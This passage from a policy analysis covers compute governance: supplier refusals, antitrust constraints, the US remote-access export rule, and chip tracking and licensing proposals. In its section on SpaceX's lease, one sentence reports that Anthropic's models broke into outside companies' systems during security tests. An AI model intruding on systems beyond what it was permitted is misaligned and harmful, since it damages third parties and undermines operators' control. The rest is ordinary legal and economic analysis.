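| Anthropic's filing, 26 October | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

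The first three accounts may describe the same deal, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. But The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* interprets Musk to mean that the notice period came after the 180 days. The October terms differ because the companies had amended and enlarged the agreements.

The notice clause lets SpaceX end the lease without giving a reason, so SpaceX does not need a safety clause to do so. But 90 days' notice is far too slow as a safety measure, because Anthropic could complete a large training run in that time. An immediate right to reclaim the compute would be fast enough, but the phrase "harm humanity" is too vague for Anthropic to know what to avoid. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what the phrase meant and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

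Musk also has commercial reasons to want the chips back. SpaceX trains models that compete with Anthropic's, and The Next Web quotes him saying SpaceX might need the capacity if compute became "super tight". He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" in that case. If SpaceX did withdraw the compute, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason.

Nobody can make SpaceX act, either. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests, and SpaceX was still making agreements with Anthropic in October. Those incidents may well not count as harming humanity, but nobody outside SpaceX knows what would. Musk did ask about safety before renting out the data centre, but his discretion gives the public little protection and leaves Anthropic exposed to a competitor's change of mind.

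### How much one refusal slows a developer

Suppose a developer gets 40, 30, 20 and 10% of its compute from four suppliers with interchangeable machines. It plans to use all of them for a training run that would take 90 days and is limited only by compute. If the 30% supplier refuses at the start, the run takes about 129 days (90 ÷ 0.7). If a rival supplier fills the gap, the run still takes 90 days.

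| Suppliers that refuse | Compute left | Length of the run if nobody fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The 10% supplier | 90% | 100 days |
| The 30% supplier | 70% | 129 days |
| The 40% supplier | 60% | 150 days |
| The 40% and 30% suppliers | 30% | 300 days |
| All four | None | The run stops |

Anthropic's compute suppliers include Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, along with the smaller Nscale and Lambda (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has also spent years building software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

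But real suppliers are not fully interchangeable for a single training run. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. If a run takes place in one supplier's data centre, a refusal by that supplier stops it until the developer can restart it elsewhere. A refusal by any other supplier might not delay the run, because the developer could absorb the loss by cutting back on experiments or public usage. A regulator that wanted to stop a particular run would therefore have to know where it was taking place.

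The effect of a refusal also depends on how scarce chips are. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily find other uses for Anthropic's capacity because frontier compute was in short supply. The same shortage would make it hard for Anthropic to replace SpaceX. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX could leave in spring 2027, before much of Anthropic's planned long-term capacity arrives. A refusal at that point might hurt Anthropic for months, but if chips were plentiful, another supplier would probably replace the lost capacity within weeks.

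### Joint refusal and antitrust law

To stop a determined developer, suppliers would all have to refuse it compute, or at least agree not to replace a supplier that did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that they would also need to share information to catch customers that split their work among suppliers.

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, but it is much stricter when competitors agree to refuse someone. The closest precedent is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A manufacturer alleged that gas companies would not supply gas for its burners because the burners lacked a trade association's seal of approval. It said the association's tests were not objective and that competing manufacturers influenced them. The Supreme Court held that this would violate antitrust law if true. Cloud companies that agreed to refuse any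 model without a particular safety certificate would be doing something very similar.

A safety motive may not be a defence for providers that jointly refuse compute. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. Courts do not automatically condemn every joint refusal, and providers could argue that a fair and open safety standard benefits customers. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all have their own AI products, so a joint decision to cut off Anthropic would look like an attempt to remove a competitor. Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, but left a detailed antitrust analysis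 to others.

A provider could reduce the antitrust risk by deciding alone whether to refuse compute, using a published list from an independent body. If its rivals independently did the same, there would be no agreement for authorities to prosecute. But the providers could not safely promise one another to follow the list, so each would worry that a rival would take the customers it refused.

A legal duty solves most of this problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments require cloud providers to deny compute above a set threshold to unverified users. Providers would then be refusing customers because the law required it rather than by agreement with competitors, and none could win a customer by being more lenient.

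A law that only encouraged refusal would give providers less protection. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone connections to a Texas broker without giving the broker notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's role under securities law did not excuse a joint refusal made this way. Congress could grant providers an explicit antitrust exemption, but after *Silver* it would be wise to require fair procedures too.

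### Developers with their own data centres

Google, Meta and SpaceX can train models on their own machines, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as entirely beyond a cloud provider's sanctions. A government would have to order these companies directly to stop training.

Many developers own some of their compute and rent the rest, which limits the effect of a refusal. If every outside supplier refused a developer that owned 60% of its compute, a run that needed all its owned and rented compute would take about 1.7 times as long, while a developer that owned none would have to stop.

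Forlini describes Anthropic Direct, a programme of dedicated data centres intended to reduce Anthropic's reliance on suppliers that also compete with it. Partners will secure the sites and power, run the buildings and lease the compute to Anthropic. These partners could still physically cut Anthropic off, but a law that covered only the large cloud companies might not apply to them. Legislators should therefore define compute providers by their control over the machines.

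Frequent discretionary refusals would probably speed up this move. A developer that feared losing its compute because a rival disliked its policies would have a strong reason to build or lease its own. Providers would then have less power over it when a serious safety problem arose.

### Stopping too early or too late

A wrongful suspension of a training run mainly costs money. At $2 per chip-hour, suspending the 100,000-chip run for a week would waste about $34 million. Under AWS's standard terms, the customer would bear most of that loss because it has to keep paying the fees it incurs during a suspension and cannot claim lost profits.

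Suspending a public service does more damage. Anthropic's revenue was about $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $184 million a day. If all its providers wrongly cut it off for a week, it could lose about $1.3 billion in revenue, and the businesses that depend on its models would also lose money.

The harm from acting too late depends on what the model is doing. During training, a delay of a few days may not matter much if the model is still well short of dangerous abilities and stays under control. Once the developer has finished the model and copied it elsewhere, stopping the original machines achieves little. In the 90-day example, an order could prevent the model's completion on day 85 but not on day 95. If a model already in use is helping with a cyberattack, even a few hours' delay could be serious.

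The more a suspension costs, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose an unsafe model would cause $10 billion of harm and a week's suspension would prevent it. Suspending the training run costs $34 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 300. Suspending the public service costs at least $1.3 billion, so the chance would have to be above about 1 in 8. Larger potential harms would justify acting on weaker evidence.

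These figures support pausing a suspicious training run early but keeping the developer's existing services online, unless the deployed model is itself the danger. A provider could do this only if it knew which machines ran which model.

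## US export controls on remote access to AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, US export law has required data centres abroad to find out who owns their large customers, and in some cases to get an American licence before serving them. No other law in force comes as close to making compute owners act as enforcers. But its purpose is national security, not model safety. A data centre needs a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company but not to an American one, regardless of how carefully either company tests its models.

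### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

The United States has restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that proposed the 2024 customer checks, administers these controls. Until November they covered the chips but not their use over the internet, so a company that could not ship an H100 to China could still rent one to a customer there. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS repeated this view in 2014.

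Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, says this was discovered only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The university spent about $28,000, which at $2 per chip-hour would buy 14,000 chip-hours, or under nine minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips. The case matters because no law required Amazon to check who the customer was or to tell the US government.

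Chinese companies could not avoid the licence requirement by building their own data centres abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS (2026) confirmed this in guidance on 31 May, but allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using chips they already had until further notice. The remaining gap was that a Malaysian company, for example, could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one.

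### Heim and Egan's argument

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, told BIS that the government could control rented compute more precisely than exported chips, because a cloud provider can keep checking its customers and cut them off at any time.

From this, Heim and Egan concluded that the government should leave most of the rental market open. Providers would refuse compute for training runs above 10^26 operations only to companies of particular concern, such as those on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Heim and Egan opposed a ban on whole countries because they expected it to cost American providers business, send customers to less regulated countries, and give China more reason to develop its own chips. They also thought American developers would probably be the first to build the next generation of models and discover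 its dangers, and the government could then tighten the rules quickly.

They also wanted cloud companies to report every six months how much compute they rented to each region. A sudden rise in smaller Chinese contracts might mean that a developer was splitting up a large training run, or that Chinese companies were moving minor jobs abroad to free their chips at home for training.

The assumption that the government can safely wait is the weak point, because a customer might train a dangerous model and copy it to its home country before the government acts.

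The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls on computing hardware to cover its use through the cloud. By spring 2026, the House had passed the bill and the Senate was considering it, according to Issues in Science and Technology. BIS then acted under its existing powers and went further than Heim and Egan had recommended.

### What section 744.24 requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect on publication and BIS may revise it after hearing from the public. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Its main provision on cloud access, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, works as follows:

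1. **Transactions.** A company may need a licence to export advanced AI chips or servers, to re-export them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them to a new user or use within a foreign country. BIS often disregards small amounts of American content in foreign-made products, but not here.
2. **Knowledge.** The company needs the licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to certain customers. As in the 2024 proposal, being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge.
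3. **Customers.** The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese.
4. **Volume.** Compute is significant above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules.
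5. **Linked data centres.** Sites count together if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.
6. **Changes of use.** If a data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold after it has received its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence. This applies even to an owner that took no part in the original sale.
7. **Existing services.** A data centre that was already serving them on this scale has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions".
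8. **Exception.** No licence is necessary for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users.

BIS decides licence applications case by case, so a licence requirement is not a ban. Applicants cannot yet know how strict BIS will be.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to give a Chinese customer access to a large enough number of its chips. The rule also tightens the checks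 that foundries must make on chip designers.

Section 744.24 regulates exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that have never left the United States, and a Chinese company could still rent a cluster in Virginia without a licence. Wiley's lawyers likewise conclude that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position but not entirely abandoned it. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap because it would cover remote use itself. Section 744.24 would almost certainly not have covered Shenzhen University's $28,000 account either, because the account was far too small.

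### The threshold in chips

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Newer chips reach it sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough.

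The section 744.24 threshold, about 760 H100s, is a very small cluster by frontier standards. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $13 million a year. A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to limit a rival country's total computing power, because many medium-sized clusters add up. A safety rule aimed at the largest training runs could set a much higher threshold. Completing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s at the same utilisation, 42 times the export-control threshold.

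TPP is also easier to check than the size of a training run. It measures the computing capacity available to a customer, so a data centre can read it from the contract without knowing how heavily the customer uses the chips or what for.

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres. Together, the 7,000 chips could in principle perform 10^26 operations in about 14 months. Training one model across ten sites would be slow, and connecting the sites well enough to do it might turn them into linked data centres. But the method would work for inference or for many small experiments. Section 744.24 does not itself require data centres to compare their customer lists, as Egan and Heim wanted large providers to do.

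### From the vendor to the tenant

The rule makes each company in the supply chain collect information from the next. Suppose Nvidia plans to sell 5,000 H100s to a data centre operator in Norway. Nvidia has to ask who owns the operator, who its tenants will be, and how much compute each will get. The operator can answer only if it has asked its tenants who their ultimate parent companies are. If a tenant plans to rent the chips out again, the operator also has to ask about that tenant's customers, because the rule covers indirect access.

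One prospective tenant is a Singapore start-up that wants 1,000 of the chips. Its immediate owner is a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a group in Hangzhou, so its ultimate parent is Chinese. The 1,000 H100s also exceed the threshold. If Nvidia learns this before shipping, it needs a licence.

If the Hangzhou group buys the start-up a year after delivery, Nvidia is no longer involved. The data centre would need a licence to keep serving its tenant, so it has to watch for changes of ownership throughout the contract. If the start-up had lied about its owner from the beginning, Nvidia and the data centre might both have a defence, provided they had asked properly and ignored no warning signs.

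The arrangement gives the US government leverage over foreign data centres that it could not easily inspect or prosecute. AI chips go out of date quickly, so data centres need a supply of newer ones, which they risk losing if they break the rules. The threat is much weaker against an operator that has all the chips it wants or is content to buy from Huawei.

Most of the questions have factual answers. A data centre operator can find a company's headquarters and parent in registers and ownership documents, although shell companies can hide them. The exception for recommender systems is harder to check because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs enormous recommender systems and develops leading language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. An operator that can see only chip-hours and power draw would have trouble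 telling whether ByteDance was using rented chips to recommend videos or train a chatbot.

### Repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also repealed most of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule during its last week in office, in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the rule never had any practical effect.

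Several provisions of the Diffusion Rule came closer to a safety regime than anything in section 744.24. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to King & Spalding. It would also have let approved companies build data centres abroad, within quotas, if they met strict security standards. According to BIS, these standards covered ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and included FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. Approved companies would have had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

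The Diffusion Rule was more lenient towards small buyers. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a special exception let exporters send each recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. That is more than twice the new threshold, but the two figures measure different things. The exception limited shipments, while section 744.24 limits the compute a data centre provides to certain customers.

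Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule: an exception for companies that make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The worldwide reach matters a great deal for remote access because it stops a data centre from avoiding section 744.24 by buying chips made in Taiwan.

### Objections and replies

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for naming five risky countries without publishing the evidence against each. Singapore is a centre for distributing technology and Malaysia has a large electronics industry, but neither fact proves that the country tolerates smuggling. BIS replies only that the five present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

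There is some public evidence about Singapore. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company there, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Heim and Egan also noted that Singapore accounted for 15% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2023, but Nvidia assigned sales to countries by the customer's billing address, so many of those chips may never have gone to Singapore. The case for the other four countries may be sound, but outsiders can't judge it until BIS publishes more.

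Compliance costs are a weaker objection to section 744.24 than they were to the 2024 proposal, which had no compute threshold. A tenant above the new threshold pays around $13 million a year, so even a $4,500 customer review would add only about 0.03%. The five-country requirement could cost much more. A Malaysian data centre company must wait for a licence to receive any advanced chips, while an American competitor nearby can rely on the reporting exemption.

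The rule makes several statements, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about the legality of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators may have relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and would have good reason to object if BIS now treated those projects as violations.

Heim and Egan's warning about lost business still applies, but less strongly than it would to a rule that covered only American cloud companies. Section 744.24 applies to the chip regardless of which company operates it, so a Chinese customer couldn't avoid the rule by moving from Amazon to a Malaysian provider that also uses Nvidia chips. The customer would have to use Chinese chips, go without, or find a provider willing to break the rule. The controls could still increase demand for Huawei's chips.

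The most serious doubt is about enforcement. Bureaucracy Times asks how the government will measure success, and whether better enforcement of the old rules would have achieved as much as new licences. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or blacklisting. These heavy penalties will deter evasion only if someone detects it, and in the Shenzhen case journalists did so before officials. BIS may also know less about this rule than about its others. It announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen.

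Some critics see customer checks as government surveillance of private computing. *Issues in Science and Technology* answers that providers would verify and report who their customers are, without giving the government access to customers' files. This responds well to objections about the headquarters test, but it is less complete for the recommender exception, since a data centre might have to look more closely at a customer's work to confirm that the exception applies.

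As of the start of December 2026, the rule has been in force for barely two weeks, so nobody yet knows how many licences BIS will grant or how many data centres will comply.

### Adding a safety condition

BIS could use the same licensing system to impose a safety requirement. It could grant a licence on condition that only developers with a valid safety certificate can use more than a set amount of a data centre's compute. The vendor would ask the data centre to accept the condition, and the data centre would ask its tenants for the certificate.

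BIS already attaches detailed conditions to chip exports. Its January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the amount of a product that it ships to US customers, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States before export. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created another possible model, in which the government approves specific foreign data centres in advance.

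But these conditions concern ownership, security and hardware, all of which an exporter or inspector can check. No American agency yet certifies that a model is safe, so a data centre would have no official document to ask for.

The legal authority would depend on where the training took place. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the November rule without prior notice and comment. The Act lets the government control exports, re-exports and transfers abroad for national security and foreign policy reasons. BIS already cites weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons for section 744.24, so a requirement to test models for those dangers would probably fall within that authority. A requirement to publish a safety framework, or to test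 for harms with no clear link to security, would be harder to justify.

The Act would not help regulate a cluster in Texas or Tennessee, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover OpenAI's or Anthropic's domestic training runs. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to make domestic developers report large training runs, but it relied on a power to collect information from industry, which would be a poor basis for ordering a cloud company to refuse a customer.

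A domestic law should also have different procedures from export law. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and from the main route for challenging an agency in court. Congress accepted these exemptions for decisions about foreign trade, but if the government could use the same system to halt an American company's training run, the company would need a prompt way to appeal.

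## Chip vendors and foundries after the sale

Export law applies to a chip vendor mainly when it ships a chip. After that, the buyer owns the chip and can run it for years. Nvidia cannot switch off a customer's machines the way Amazon can cut off a cloud customer, so its influence comes mostly from the buyer's continuing need for software, repairs and newer chips.

### What a vendor still controls

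A vendor could write safety conditions into its sales contracts, such as a ban on renting the chips to developers without a certificate. But a contract binds only the company that signed it. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that Lexmark, a printer company, could not use its patents to stop others from refilling and reselling its cartridges, even though the first buyers had promised to return them. Lexmark could still sue those buyers for breaking their promise. A company that bought Nvidia chips second-hand would likewise owe Nvidia nothing under the original contract.

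Software licences can bind later owners of a chip as well as the first buyer, because later owners need the software too. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce drivers, the software that operates its gaming chips, to forbid most use in data centres. A similar safety clause could forbid training above 10^26 operations without a certificate. To enforce it, Nvidia would still have to find out about a breach and sue.

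A vendor can also build a restriction into the product. In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming chips, so Nvidia designed one of them to detect Ethereum mining and run it at half speed. The chip, its firmware (built-in software) and its driver checked one another so that users could not remove the limit. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the limit, and in May 2022 a mining company published software that restored full speed. The limiter only had to recognise one well-known calculation, whereas AI training is more varied and the reward for getting round a limit would be far larger. However, OpenAI is much less likely than a smuggler to rely on hacked drivers.

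| Control | What the vendor could require | Could it carry a safety condition? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale and use terms | The buyer serves only certified developers | Yes, on paper | Later owners are not bound |
| Software licence | Every user follows the same rule | Yes, on paper | The vendor rarely sees a breach |
| Driver and firmware updates | The owner proves which chip it has and where | Better suited to identity and location | Old versions keep working |
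| Warranty and support | The owner proves it bought the chip lawfully | Better suited to identity and location | Other companies do repairs |
| Allocation of new chips | The buyer checks developers' certificates | Yes | Weak if chips are plentiful |

Many updates fix security flaws, so withholding them from an unsafe developer could make its model weights easier to steal. Refusing repairs does little to stop smugglers. By July 2025, about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that US rules barred from China.

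Allocation is the strongest of these controls while chips are scarce. If Nvidia refused to sell a cloud company its next generation of chips until the company checked its customers' certificates, the company would probably start checking. But Nvidia would be acting at its own discretion, and it has invested in some of the developers it would be policing. The threat would also work slowly, since withholding future chips would not stop a training run already under way.

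### How response times limit distance

Checking a chip's location is a more modest aim than checking a developer's safety, and physics makes it possible. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to make the trip twice. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds:

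maximum distance = 300 km × *t* ÷ 2 = 150 km × *t*

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. A reply after 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and cables don't run straight.

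A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may mean only that the network is busy. Time the chip spends computing its reply also counts as possible distance, and 5 milliseconds of computing adds 750 kilometres to the maximum distance. That would matter in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, but not in Johor. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites Tim Fist, a co-author of *Governing Through the Cloud*, as saying that the method can identify a chip's country.

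The test depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If smugglers copied the key, they could leave a small device in Singapore to respond to the test in place of a chip in Shanghai. Even a perfect test shows only where the chip is. A chip in Johor would pass every time even if a Chinese company were using it over the internet, which is why the new licence rule for data centres includes questions about customers.

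### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia revealed optional software that customers could install to monitor their chips' health and performance. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, it would also estimate the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The software used the chips' confidential computing features and came first to the Blackwell generation, which has better security for signed reports than older chips. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* notes that Nvidia presented it as a tool for managing a fleet of chips, not as a kill switch.

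On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

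The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is probably only 1 or 2% of Nvidia's chips by computing power, since they provide at least 10 million H100-equivalents of the world's AI compute. The new requirement will raise that share, but a smuggler could still buy through a server maker or a company that is not a neocloud. Nvidia will also need to penalize customers whose chips stop reporting, most obviously by refusing to sell them new ones.

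Google's parent company, Alphabet, may already track Google's own chips across its data centres to protect against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require location checks, or something equivalent, for exported AI chips.

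The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden country, as far as is practicable. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal from the chip or a periodic inspection.

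Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a serious weakness, because a company that had smuggled half its chips to China could borrow others to fill the racks on the day of the visit. Location signals would be harder to fake, and chips could send them every day.

The industry's main objection was that the technology wasn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, adds that the staff never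 put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s. It also complains that trade associations want the technology proven on a global scale before any law requires it, which can't be done without deploying it. Nvidia's decision to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that the technology isn't feasible on newer chips.

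At the start of December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but Congress was considering it and two other chip security bills for the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will not apply to chips that stay in the United States, where most frontier training takes place.

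### Chips that need a licence to run

Some proposals would let a vendor or regulator stop a chip from working. In 2025, Reuters reported that Foster wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a valid export licence. The Chip Security Act left this out. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and put off some measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

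A chip of this kind might work as follows:

1. The vendor gives each chip a unique key and firmware that checks for a licence.
2. A licensing office issues a signed file that lets the chip run for a fixed time or number of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until its owner loads a new licence.

The owner could load the file by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

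A licence like this could carry a safety condition. In the earlier example of training on 100,000 H100s, 29-day licences would expire just as the run passed 10^26 operations, and the licensing office could ask for test results before renewing them. This would work even for developers with their own data centres, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX. It would also remove much of the value of a stolen or smuggled chip, and would let a government decline to renew the licence for an exported chip that it could not recall.

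Nvidia opposes kill switches in chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s chip that encrypted phone calls but let the US government keep copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. Reber did not object to optional software that the customer controls.

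His argument is strongest against a switch that works instantly over the internet, because an attacker who gained control of it could disable thousands of data centres at once. Licences that expire slowly are safer. Suppose they last 30 days, with expiry dates spread evenly, and an attack shuts down the licensing office for a week. About 23% of chips would stop if every owner renewed at the last moment, but none would stop if owners had to renew ten days early. But a faulty licence check could still stop working chips from running, and anyone who stole the office's signing key could issue unlimited licences.

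Foreign buyers worry that the US government might refuse renewals during a trade dispute. China's top cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, after American lawmakers called for location checks. Nvidia strongly denies that its chips have any. A compulsory licence would confirm the regulator's suspicion and give Chinese companies a good reason to buy from Huawei. Buyers in Europe or the Gulf might also hesitate, unless an international body issued the licences.

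Licence checks are already common in commercial products. For example, Nvidia's software for sharing a chip among several virtual machines slows down any machine that cannot get a licence from a server. These checks only have to deter ordinary customers, whereas a licence that governs frontier training has to withstand tampering by an owner who has physical possession of the chip and may have the help of a state.

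Experts disagree widely about whether hardware can be made that secure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates for building verification hardware that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even on favourable assumptions, the board expected sophisticated on-chip methods to take a few years to reach enough of the world's compute. Millions of chips without such methods would keep working in the meantime.

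### What Nvidia may have known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data centre company based in Singapore. It bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged orders worth nearly $12 billion for Chinese companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Inquisitr also relays accusations that Megaspeed used subsidiaries to arrange the movement of hundreds of thousands of advanced processors into China. Megaspeed says it takes US export law extremely seriously.

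At an illustrative $40,000 each, $4 billion buys 100,000 chips. For an order that large, Nvidia would normally know who the buyer was and where the chips were supposed to go, and it could compare the order with the electricity available at the site. If 100,000 H100s need at least 125 megawatts and the buyer's data centres can supply only 50, most of the chips must be somewhere else. Large orders on behalf of Chinese companies would have been a good reason to ask where the chips were, though not proof of a violation, since those companies could legally rent chips abroad until November 2026.

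How much Nvidia knew is still in dispute. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in a written statement to Congress that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. He acknowledged during about 11 hours of closed-door questioning on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up there. Both statements could be true if other companies diverted the chips. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang's defence is that Nvidia didn't know, and that a Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company.

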